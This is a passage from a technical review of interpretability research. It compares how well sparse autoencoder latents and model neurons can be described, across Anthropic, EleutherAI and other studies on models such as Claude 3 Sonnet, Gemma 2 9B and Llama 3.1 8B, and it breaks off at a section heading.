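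As a baseline, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an SAE with random weights on the residual stream after layer 20. Its latents are random directions with a threshold, like those that the Pythia project had tried. They scored much worse than trained latents, although their average was clearly above zero. This shows that training the dictionary improves its scores, but not how neurons would compare, because the study did not score them. Neurons are also trained, and there is no reason to suppose that they would do as badly as random directions.

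Gemma Scope, the collection of open dictionaries that grew out of this work, contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. For interpretability, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reprints the two results from *Jumping Ahead* and adds no new explanation scores and no results for neurons, so it does not fill the gap. The release did make the gap easier to fill, because other groups could download the dictionaries instead of training their own, and training them had taken more than a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3.

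Scores for latents alone are hard to interpret, even as evidence about latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the usual quality measures and automated explanation scores did not distinguish the two. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input tokens, so a dictionary trained on them can contain latents that respond to particular words. A high score may therefore come from structure in the text rather than anything the model has learned. The random SAE in *Jumping Ahead* does not rule this out, because its dictionary was random but the underlying model was fully trained.

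## Anthropic's comparisons in a one-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's interpretability team published two comparisons of latents with neurons, one on a very small model in 2023 and one on a commercial model in 2024. The earlier study is much more thorough. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They then trained SAEs with the canonical loss on the activations of the model's 512 MLP neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The comparison uses a dictionary of 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron.

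### A layer of 512 neurons

The comparison is unusually fair because latents and neurons both describe the same hidden layer and, since the block uses ReLU, neither has negative activations. However, the latents were sparser. In the random passages used for scoring, 88% of an average latent's activations were zero, against 54% for an average neuron, and Bricken and colleagues did not make the neurons sparser before scoring them.

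In other ways, the one-layer model favors dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a small model probably has fewer features to find, and because very long training might make those features cleaner. The layer has only 512 neurons to represent everything in the Pile, so each neuron probably serves more purposes than it would in a wider layer. One neuron, for example, is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The gap between latent and neuron scores could therefore be wider here than in larger models. However, Bills and colleagues found that neuron scores fell as models grew, which could instead make the gap wider in larger models.

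The comparison covers 3,636 of the dictionary's 4,096 latents. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 that were never active in 100 million tokens and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. They regard the very rare latents as an artefact of training and found almost none of them interpretable, so including them would have lowered the average score.

The dictionary also misses part of what the layer does. Replacing the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstruction worsens the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the MLP block would. The largest dictionary reduces this to 5.5%, but the ratings and scores below are for the smaller one.

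### Ratings by a person

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without being told which were which. To avoid judging units only by their top examples, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn first interpreted each unit using the examples and the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next. He then rated individual intervals against that interpretation, using the following rubric.

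| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| how well the most active tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| how well the effects on the next token fit it | 0–3 |
| if some effects did not fit, whether they were clearly separate in size from those that did | 0–1 |
| how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its effects has no inconsistent effects to separate. Bricken and colleagues subjectively considered units scoring above 8 quite interpretable.

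The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis for at least half the neurons. This gap is much wider than in any other comparison of explanations in this early work. It cannot result from how a language model explains or scores, because no language model was involved.

The sample was fairly small, with 412 intervals from 162 units. Intervals from the same unit share one interpretation, so the number of independent observations is closer to 162. The only rater belonged to the team and had helped write the rubric. He did not see the labels, but he could probably guess the type of many units from the examples, since a unit active on four unrelated kinds of text is likely to be a neuron. Outside raters would have made the result more convincing, but it is hard to see how such a bias could turn a modest difference into 12 against 0.

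The points for output effects matter little here, since they account for at most 3 of the latents' 12. The latents therefore earned at least 9 of the 11 points available on the rest of the rubric.

Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones, even for latents. The clearest example is a latent for Arabic script, which Bricken and colleagues studied because a program can recognise Arabic characters without human judgement. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. If the learned direction is slightly off from the right one, the latent would activate on other tokens mainly at low levels.

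### Claude's predictions of activity

For a larger test, Bricken and colleagues used a version of simulation in which Claude 2, an Anthropic model, both wrote the descriptions and predicted activity from them. They changed the choice of passages considerably, making each one nine tokens long and using different ones for the two tasks.

| Passages | For the description | For the predictions |
|---|---|---|
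| from the highest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| from 12 other intervals, two each | 24 | 24 |
| random | 5 | 10 |
| the unit's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| total | 49 | 60 |

A third of the scoring passages are therefore possible near misses. If a latent is active on "the" in writing about machine learning, these passages contain "the" in other kinds of text, so a description that mentions only "the" will produce false alarms. This design addresses a complaint that Gao and colleagues later made about loose descriptions.

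The 60 passages give 540 predictions per unit, on a scale from 0 to 9. The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and real activations, which is the Pearson correlation of their ranks. The two correlations can differ substantially. Suppose a unit has activations (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 9) on six tokens and the scorer predicts (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9). The Pearson correlation is 0.99, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.77, because ranking gives the weak activation nearly as much weight as the strong one.

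Latents scored significantly higher than neurons by Spearman correlation. Bricken and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations, and the distributions were almost identical. This suggests that the difference did not come from using Spearman correlation, which could have lowered neurons' scores because they have more weak activity to predict incorrectly.

Anthropic also checked whether information had leaked to the scorer. Claude sometimes failed to mark off its final description, so the scorer received its whole chain of reasoning, which could include words that activate the unit. This happened for 13% of latents and 19% of neurons, so any unfair advantage went to neurons more often. Units with these long descriptions did not score very differently from the others.

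The result is more sensitive to how much each passage counts. Half the scoring passages come from the unit's own activation intervals, whereas a rare latent is inactive in almost all ordinary text. To correct for this, Bricken and colleagues recalculated the correlation with weights. A token from a random passage had a weight of 1. A token from an activation interval had a weight of

$$w = (\text{share of tokens on which the unit is active}) \times (\text{share of that activity in the interval})$$

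and the near misses took the weight of the highest interval. For a latent active on one token in 10,000, with a tenth of its activity in a given interval, $w$ is 0.00001. Nearly all the weight then falls on ten random passages, a total of 90 tokens.

With these weights, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Bricken and colleagues see this as a weakness of the weighting, because a description can do well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and a few false alarms on random text ruin its score. They suggest that the neurons' scores changed less because neurons are active more often in random passages, so their descriptions have some nonzero activations to predict.

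That explanation is reasonable, since 90 tokens are too few to reveal much about a unit that is active once in 10,000. But the weighted score is also closer to performance on ordinary text. The latents' clear lead in the unweighted test therefore holds for a mixture rich in active passages and near misses. Their descriptions may not predict activity equally well on a random web page, where the rate of false alarms matters far more.

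### Effects on the next token

All the scores so far concern the text on which a unit is active. Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the same descriptions predict what a unit does to the model's output. In a one-layer model this is easy to calculate. The MLP block is the last step before the output, so a unit's effect on each logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) is nearly proportional to its activation. If $d_i$ is the unit's direction in the space of neurons and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the effects are approximately

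$$\ell_i \approx W_U W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

apart from an adjustment for normalisation. For a neuron, $d_i$ has a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere, so the formula treats latents and neurons alike.

For each unit, Claude received the description it had earlier written of that unit, along with 100 tokens. Fifty were random, and 50 came from among the tokens whose logits the unit raises most. Claude had to decide which tokens could plausibly follow when the unit is active. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, so the latents' margin over chance was three times as large. The medians were 74% and 53%. The neurons' average is well above their median, so a minority of neurons must have scored considerably higher than the rest.

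The dictionary was trained only on the neurons' activations, not on their effects on the output, so training did not directly favour latents with predictable effects. This makes the test a useful check on the activity scores. The test is not fully independent of those scores, because the explainer saw the ten tokens that each unit promotes most. Bricken and colleagues left those ten out of the test, but the next 50 are often of the same kind. For example, the Arabic latent's top tokens are pieces of Arabic script, and anyone who has seen ten of them can guess many of the others. The test's scores therefore measure how well a description covers both a unit's inputs and its effects, rather than how well the inputs alone predict the effects.

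### A transformer with shuffled weights

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the trained transformer's weight matrices. This kept the same set of weights but removed what the model had learned. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations and scored the latents in all three ways.

| Test | Trained model's latents | Trained model's neurons | Shuffled model's latents |
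|---|---|---|---|
| human rating | median 12 | median 0 | lower than the trained model's latents |
| predicted activity | higher than neurons | lower than latents | highest median of the two dictionaries |
| predicted output effects | median 74% | median 53% | median 50% |

The shuffled model's latents scored higher on predicted activity than the trained model's because many of them respond to every occurrence of a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. Such latents are very easy to describe, and they were more common and more consistent in the shuffled model. Later results from Heap and colleagues on Pythia suggest that this is not limited to one small model.

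Having many single-token latents can therefore raise a dictionary's automated activity score, whether or not the model itself uses them. To test whether this explained the whole gap between latents and neurons, Bricken and colleagues set aside the single-token latents, defined as those whose strongest activation was on the same token in all 20 top examples. Among the remaining latents, those of the trained model scored higher than those of the shuffled model, whose scores were distributed much like the neurons', so the trained model's latents still outscored the neurons.

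The trained model also does better on the other two tests. In the human ratings, the shuffled model's latents formed two groups. One scored 0, like most neurons, and the other scored above 0 but below the trained latents, partly because the output effects made no sense. Predictions of those effects were no better than chance, as they must be when the output weights are shuffled. The evidence that the trained latents are better units than neurons comes from all three tests together, of which the automated activity score is the weakest.

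### The comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) moved from a one-layer model to a much more capable one, training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model at the time. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

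The dictionaries were trained on the residual stream halfway through the model rather than on an MLP block. Templeton and colleagues compared their latents with MLP neurons, not with the coordinates of the residual stream. This is a stronger baseline than the one Cunningham and colleagues used in most of their tests, but the latents and neurons no longer describe the same vector. If the model spreads a feature over several layers, a residual-stream latent can combine its parts, which no single neuron can do. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly for this reason. Some of the latents' lead may therefore come from training the dictionaries on the residual stream.

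Anthropic's researchers first inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons seemed significantly less interpretable than the latents and were typically active in several unrelated contexts. This check was informal and did not use the rubric or blind ratings of the earlier study.

Templeton and colleagues next scored 100 random latents and 100 random neurons with the same pipeline as in the one-layer model, but with the more capable Claude 3 Opus describing the units and predicting their activations. The latents again scored significantly higher on average. The scores are presented as distributions in a chart, without an exact figure for the gap. A sample of 100 units of each kind is enough to detect a large difference, but 100 latents are a tiny fraction of a dictionary with at least a million.

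In a second automated test, which did not use predictions, Claude 3 Opus read a unit's description and text on which the unit was active, then rated the match from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the whole passage, a 1 meant it was only vaguely related or applied elsewhere in the passage, a 2 meant it was loosely related to the active text or fitted the words nearby, and a 3 meant it cleanly identified the active text. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons from the previous layer.

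These ratings measure specificity, meaning how reliably the described concept is present when the unit is active, but not how reliably the unit is active when the concept is present. A latent that responded to only one in ten mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and to nothing else, would get a perfect rating. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how reliably a latent responds to its concept, because that requires an unbiased collection of text about each concept. They tested a Golden Gate Bridge latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it was the most active latent, on average, in each one.

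*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by an outside researcher who had also trained SAEs, criticizes the same latent's name for describing only its strongest activations. Claude 3 Opus rated the bridge as irrelevant to the median passage on which the latent is active. The latent activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, and its weakest activations often have no visible connection to the name.

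Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that specificity falls as activations weaken. They respond that the largest activations most influence the model's behaviour, and that setting the weak ones to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. This is a fair defence when judging a latent on its own, but a comparison should treat neurons the same way. Neurons tend to have far more weak activity than latents, so ignoring it might improve their specificity more, and these tests do not show whether the gap between the two would remain.

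### Correlations with single neurons

Higher scores for latents would be less interesting if many latents were copies of easily explained neurons. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues checked for such copies by correlating a latent's activations with those of every neuron. They found no close match for the latents they studied in detail. For a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, the closest neuron had a correlation of 0.18 and also responded to code, HTML and parts of web addresses. For a latent that responds to Hebrew, the highest correlation was 0.1.

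Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the method on another one-layer model and examined how neurons make up each latent's direction. In a comment published with the paper, he reports that 4% of the latents are each explained well by a single neuron, another 4% by a group of two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% are spread over many neurons. He also found a significant fraction of the latents interpretable, so the basic result does not depend on Anthropic's model or code.

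Latents also recur across models more reliably than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and matched each unit with its most similar counterpart. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons. Part of this difference may be because each latent had thousands of possible matches, while each neuron had only 512.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues correlated a random subset of latents from the dictionary of 1 million with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, they found no strongly correlated neuron, by which they meant one with a correlation above 0.3. They also inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of latents and saw almost no resemblance in meaning. No coordinate of the residual stream was strongly correlated with the latents either.

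*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is, on the contrary, remarkably high. The post guesses that about 240,000 neurons precede the middle layer, and simulates the best match among that many unrelated neurons over 100,000 tokens. The result does not even reach 0.02. A standard approximation agrees. For $N$ unrelated neurons with roughly bell-shaped activations over $n$ tokens, the largest correlation that arises by luck is about

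$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 240{,}000}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.016$$

So the objection is right that a correlation of 0.3 reflects a real relationship. But unrelated neurons are a poor standard of comparison, because the neurons in question help to produce the residual stream from which the latent is calculated, and both respond to the same text. The post also asks for a simple random process that gives correlations of 0.3 without assigning much weight to individual neurons. Such a process exists. Suppose all $N$ neurons have the same variance, every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, and the latent is their plain sum. Its correlation with any one of them is

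$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}} \approx \sqrt{\rho}$$

for large $N$. If $\rho$ is 0.09, the latent has a correlation of 0.3 with every neuron, although each contributes only one part in 240,000. Sonnet's neurons are surely less uniform than this, but a correlation of 0.3 clearly does not require a latent to depend heavily on one neuron.

Polysemanticity can produce the same correlation. By the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rule for simulation scores, a neuron with eleven equally common and equally strong meanings has a correlation of about 0.30 with a latent that responds to only one of them. The neuron is active whenever the latent is, so the correlation is far stronger than chance. But the neuron would be a poor substitute for the latent, since ten-elevenths of its activity would concern the other meanings. This fits what Templeton and colleagues saw when they inspected the best matches.

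The correlations are therefore much too high to be accidental and, for most latents, much too low for the neuron to be a copy. The other 18% of latents, nearly 190,000 in the smallest dictionary if the sample is typical, each have at least one neuron with a correlation above 0.3. Since that correlation could be 0.35 or 0.95, the share of latents that duplicate a neuron could be anywhere from close to zero to 18%.

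## Detection and fuzzing scores on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B

Anthropic scored its neurons without removing their weak activations, so sparser neurons might have scored much better. Paulo and colleagues tested this on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, by keeping only the strongest neurons on each token. The latents still scored higher, by a moderate margin on Gemma and a very wide one on Llama. A later study of the same Llama model found almost no gap, so the details of the test matter.

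### Treating a description as a classifier

In simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues ask it only for yes-or-no answers, which in effect makes the description a classifier that sorts passages into active and inactive. A description can be too broad, like "stop" in Gao and colleagues' example, or too narrow. EleutherAI's post about an early version of the pipeline gives "stop after don't" as a description that is too narrow, because it would miss phrases like "won't stop".

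Detection and fuzzing, which use yes-or-no answers, are also cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per latent, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600, or $18,700 if the scorer's probabilities are not available.

Each unit gets 100 active passages and 100 inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues divide the unit's active passages into ten equal groups by activation strength and draw ten from each, so weak activity counts as much as strong. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions and scores of this kind, gives the formula for the fuzzing score:

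$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$P$ and $N$ are the numbers of active and inactive passages, $TP$ is the number of active passages that the scorer accepts, and $TN$ is the number of inactive passages that it rejects. Suppose the scorer accepts 40 of 100 active passages and 10 of 100 inactive ones. The two rates, $TP/P$ and $TN/N$, are 0.4 and 0.9, and the score is their average, 0.65. Because the two groups are the same size, this equals plain accuracy, with 130 of 200 answers correct. In the early version, detection used 50 active and 20 inactive passages, so a scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71% of the time but would still have scored 0.5.

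A broad description can have the same score of 0.65 as a narrow one, for instance by correctly matching 90 active passages and wrongly matching 60 inactive ones. The score therefore doesn't show which kind of mistake a description leads to.

Polysemanticity has a simple effect on this score. If a unit responds equally often to $m$ unrelated things, and the description covers one of them perfectly with no false alarms, the scorer catches $1/m$ of the active passages and rejects all the inactive ones. The score is then

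$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

which is 0.75 for two meanings, about 0.63 for four and 0.55 for ten.

Half the test passages are active, a much higher share than in ordinary text. If a unit is active in one passage in 1,000, a scorer using the description from the example above would correctly accept 40 of the 100 active passages in a sample of 100,000 and wrongly accept 9,990 others. Only about one accepted passage in 250 would be active. A description that caught every active passage with the same rate of false alarms would score 0.95, but still only about one accepted passage in 100 would be active. These scores are useful for comparing units under the same conditions, but they are a poor guide to how well anyone could find a unit's activity in a web page.

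### How the two tests work

After the explainer writes a description from its 40 passages, the scorer tests it. In detection, the scorer receives the description and five new passages in random order, and answers yes or no to whether each passage as a whole matches the description. The prompt includes a few solved examples, one of which uses the description "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The given answers are yes for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. They are also no for a passage about a "defensive end" but yes for one that mentions only tackles and guards, so even the solved example doesn't make clear how literally the scorer should read a description.

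Fuzzing uses the same format, but some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer should answer yes only if every marked token fits the description. With the same football description, the scorer should answer yes to a passage with "tight end" marked, but no to a passage about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked, even though its topic is football. Fuzzing is thus meant to check that a description identifies the right words as well as the right kind of passage.

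How well fuzzing works depends on where the incorrect cases come from. In the early version, EleutherAI marked the wrong tokens in passages where the latent was active. The scorer did badly on these cases, perhaps because the task was too hard. In the design Neuronpedia describes, the incorrect cases are inactive passages with random tokens marked. It uses 100 active and 100 inactive passages, the same numbers that Paulo and colleagues report.

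The two designs can give very different scores. For example, a latent might be active on "salt" in recipes and have the description "recipes". If the scorer judges only by topic, the description scores 0.5 in the early design, because the correct and incorrect markings are both in recipes and the scorer accepts both. In the later design, the description scores close to 1, because the incorrect cases are rarely recipes and the scorer rejects them. Fuzzing in the later design therefore partly measures the same thing as detection.

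Like simulation, detection and fuzzing also lack near misses when they use random text, since most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the data. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking harder cases from passages that activate similar latents. In its early tests on a GPT-2 dictionary, EleutherAI instead had a language model write ten passages to fit each description. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the passages failed to activate the latent.

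A Gemma latent described as responding to feminine third-person pronouns and nouns for women scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, described as responding to verbs of "necessity, ability, preparedness, or opportunity", scored 0.63 on detection and 0.59 on fuzzing. For the "buffer" latent, the description that included "buff" and Buffy scored 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing, while the narrower one, about separation and protection, scored 0.74 and 0.80.

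### Latents against top-k neurons

Paulo and colleagues report the following medians. The brackets contain the range of the middle half of the units.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | | |
| 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| neurons, top 32 | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| neurons, top 256 | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
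| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | |
| 262,000 residual-stream latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| 262,000 MLP latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| neurons, top 32 | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| neurons, top 256 | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |
| **Controls** | | |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| random description | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

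An appendix to the same paper gives the Llama dictionaries only 65,000 latents, but Neuronpedia also lists the residual-stream one with 262,000.

Every dictionary scored higher than every set of neurons on both tests. On Gemma, the larger dictionary scored 0.14 higher than the top-32 neurons on fuzzing and 0.15 higher on detection, and the distributions overlapped somewhat. On Llama, the residual-stream latents scored 0.26 higher than the top-32 neurons on fuzzing and 0.30 higher on detection. Three-quarters of the latents in each Llama dictionary scored at least 0.69 on fuzzing, while three-quarters of the top-32 neurons scored no more than 0.62.

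Making the neurons sparser, by cutting the number active from 256 to 32, raised Gemma's medians by only 0.02 or 0.03 and Llama's by 0.01 or not at all. These gains are small given how much less text a description must cover after the cut. Both models have 14,336 neurons in each MLP block. If activity were spread evenly, the average neuron would be active somewhere in 44% of 32-token passages with 256 neurons active, but in only 7% with 32 active.

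The smaller Gemma dictionary is the closest match for the top-32 neurons, because it has about as many units and is nearly as sparse. Its latents still score 0.11 higher on both detection and fuzzing, so most of the Gemma gap must come from something other than the number of units or how rarely they are active. The dictionary with eight times as many latents widens the lead by only 0.03 or 0.04. Llama has no matched pair, because its dictionaries have 18 times as many latents as a block has neurons. If dictionary size matters about as much on Llama as on Gemma, it explains only a small part of the Llama gap.

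Anthropic's comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet set residual-stream latents against MLP neurons, so the difference in site could have contributed to the gap in scores. In Llama, MLP latents score nearly as high as residual-stream latents, and the choice of site accounts for 0.02 of the gap between latents and neurons on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection.

Rarely active latents may also bias the scores. Describing and scoring a latent requires 140 passages in which it is active. Many of the 30% of latents that were hardly ever active in Gemma's larger dictionary could not have met this requirement, but nearly every top-32 neuron could, since the average one is active more than 20,000 times in 10 million tokens. In the worst case, the scores omit all 30%, and all of the missing latents would have scored near chance. The median of the full dictionary would then fall at about the 29th percentile of the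 scored latents, or roughly 0.68 on fuzzing and 0.65 on detection. That would reduce the lead over the top-32 neurons to about 0.06, a little under half its current size.

The gap is also larger than the effect of any change Paulo and colleagues made to the pipeline. They tested these changes on the larger Gemma dictionary, where the standard pipeline has median scores of 0.76 and 0.74.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection |
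|---|---|---|
| explainer sees only the strongest passages | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| explainer sees 10 passages instead of 40 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the descriptions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a person writes the descriptions | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B writes the descriptions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B writes and scores them | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The latents' median scores stay above those of Gemma's neurons under the standard pipeline, even when a much weaker model serves as both explainer and scorer for the latents. However, these trials involved only latents. A stronger explainer might improve descriptions of polysemantic neurons more than those of latents, because a polysemantic neuron's description has to cover several unrelated things.

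### Random dictionaries and random descriptions

The two controls show how latents and neurons score when there is little or nothing to explain. The random SAE has 131,072 latents with random directions and keeps the 50 strongest on each token. Its latents scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Llama's top-32 neurons scored 0.55 and 0.53, no better than the random directions.

The random SAE has the size and approximate sparsity of the Gemma dictionaries and probably ran on Gemma, so this comparison is probably across two models. Within Gemma, neurons clearly score higher than random directions on fuzzing (0.62 versus 0.55), as one would expect of a privileged basis in a trained model. Llama has the same kind of gated MLP block and the same number of neurons, and there is no obvious reason its neurons should be so much harder to describe.

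Scores for random descriptions vary widely by chance. If the scorer guessed on 200 passages, half of all scores would fall between about 0.48 and 0.52. On fuzzing, the middle half of the scores for random descriptions covers a much wider range, from 0.45 to 0.57, because a wrong description can still happen to fit the active passages or the inactive ones. A quarter of these descriptions scored 0.57 or more, above the median Llama neuron. For most individual Llama neurons, the score is therefore not good evidence that the description captured anything, although the neurons as a group score slightly above random descriptions.

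By the formula for polysemantic units, Llama's fuzzing score of 0.55 corresponds to a neuron with ten equally common meanings and a perfect description of one of them. Gemma's 0.62 corresponds to about four meanings. The real descriptions are surely less tidy, but the comparison gives a sense of how polysemantic Llama's neurons would have to be to score this low. Alternatively, Llama's neurons may have patterns that were missed because of how the neurons were selected or described.

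### Agreement with people and between scores

To check whether the scores measure what a person would recognise as a good description, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 latent descriptions fitted particular passages. The scale had four steps, from "not related to the text" to a description that accounts for the active tokens. The raters judged 700 passages, at least five for each latent. Separately, Paulo and colleagues computed the three main scores for about 600 latents of the larger Gemma dictionary to see how closely the scores agree.

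| Correlation with | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| human ratings | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| simulation | 0.70 | 0.45 | – |
| detection | 0.74 | – | 0.45 |

Fuzzing agrees best with the human ratings, though with only 81 descriptions the difference between correlations of 0.69 and 0.60 could be chance. Two scores that need less compute did much worse. One measures how close a passage is to the description in the vector space of a small text-embedding model, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.32. The other measures whether the description makes the passage easier for a language model to predict, and its correlation was 0.34.

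The low correlation of 0.45 between detection and simulation makes sense, because detection is scored on whole passages and simulation on individual tokens. A description such as "text about cooking" can do well on detection and badly on simulation. Fuzzing correlates well with both, so it is reassuring that latents outscore neurons by similar margins on fuzzing and detection, even if the two tests are partly redundant.

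The human ratings cover only latents. They show that people and scorers tend to agree on which latents have good descriptions, but not whether a scorer is equally fair to a neuron whose description is a list of unrelated things. In a later check that used no descriptions, Paulo and Belrose asked people to pick out the one passage of five that did not activate a latent. For 56 latents of a very small model, people's accuracy correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.50. This supports the view that fuzzing reflects a real property of the latent as well as the wording of its description, but this check didn't include neurons either.

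According to *automating interpretability with agents 2*, descriptions from an AI agent that could investigate latents scored as well as those from EleutherAI's standard pipeline, while descriptions by human experts with all of Neuronpedia's tools scored lower than both. The experts may have understood the latents less well, or they may have written descriptions that are good for a reader but less useful to a scorer.

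Individual scores can also change a lot when someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated detection and fuzzing on about 250 latents each from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. For each change, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A share of 1 would mean every latent kept its score, and they regard anything under 0.5 as poor.

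| What changed | Detection, Pythia / Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia / Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| random choice of active passages | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| wording of the description | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Fuzzing scores changed considerably even when a description was only paraphrased, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. This seems at odds with fuzzing's good agreement with human ratings. Part of the explanation may be that their version, unlike EleutherAI's, scores individual tokens and uses Gemini Flash as the scorer.

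Average scores varied much less than individual scores. Across four collections of text, including Wikipedia and computer code, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The 0.30 gap between the medians of the two large groups on Llama is about nine times that range. Noise in individual units' scores cannot explain this gap, but a consistent difference in how the pipeline treats latents and neurons could.

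### What remains uncertain about the neurons

The abstract that Paulo and colleagues released in 2024 described latents as "much more interpretable than neurons", even after top-k selection was applied to the neurons. The abstract published in 2025 omits that sentence, but the body of the paper still describes neurons as significantly worse. The published abstract also omits a sentence about the similarity of dictionaries in neighbouring layers, so both sentences may have been cut for length.

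The paper is mainly about how to describe latents well, and its comparison with neurons has only four rows, two values of $k$ for each of two models, with no breakdown by layer. In Gemma's larger dictionary, though, latents in the earliest layers scored lower than the rest, and scores stayed roughly constant after the first few layers. In the simulation results on Pythia-70M, by contrast, the latents' advantage was greatest in the early layers and almost vanished by the end. Without neuron scores for each layer, the results don't show whether the gap between latents and neurons on Gemma or Llama changes with depth.

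The dictionaries may not be the best available either. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found that transcoder latents outscore SAE latents in the same pipeline.

Latents that score low on these tests may also have a clear effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring, which strengthens a latent while the model writes and checks whether a description of the latent's effects helps a scorer recognise them. On Gemma 2 9B, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test than those with high ones. The baselines were random latents and random descriptions. Some neurons with low fuzzing scores might likewise have effects that are easy to describe.

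The treatment of negative activations may matter more. Paulo and colleagues define top-k neurons as the most activated ones on a given token, and do not mention splitting neurons by sign. If they ranked neurons by signed value, negative activations would rarely reach the top 32, so each neuron would be scored almost entirely on its positive activations. If they ranked by absolute value, a neuron's positive and negative activations would share one description. A neuron with one clear meaning for each sign, both equally common, would then score at most 0.75 if the description covered only one meaning. If the neuron were split into two units, each could score 1. But both models have gated neurons, so mixing signs would not by itself explain why Llama's neurons scored so much lower than Gemma's.

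## The SAEBench comparison in which sparsified neurons nearly match

In EleutherAI's tests, the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B scored barely higher than random descriptions. Ye and colleagues scored neurons from the same model with a different automated test, taken from SAEBench. When they kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token, the neurons scored within 0.01 of SAE latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) introduced this test as one of eight evaluations for comparing dictionaries. The others measure properties such as how accurately a dictionary reconstructs the model's activations and how cleanly it separates known concepts.

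### How SAEBench computes the score

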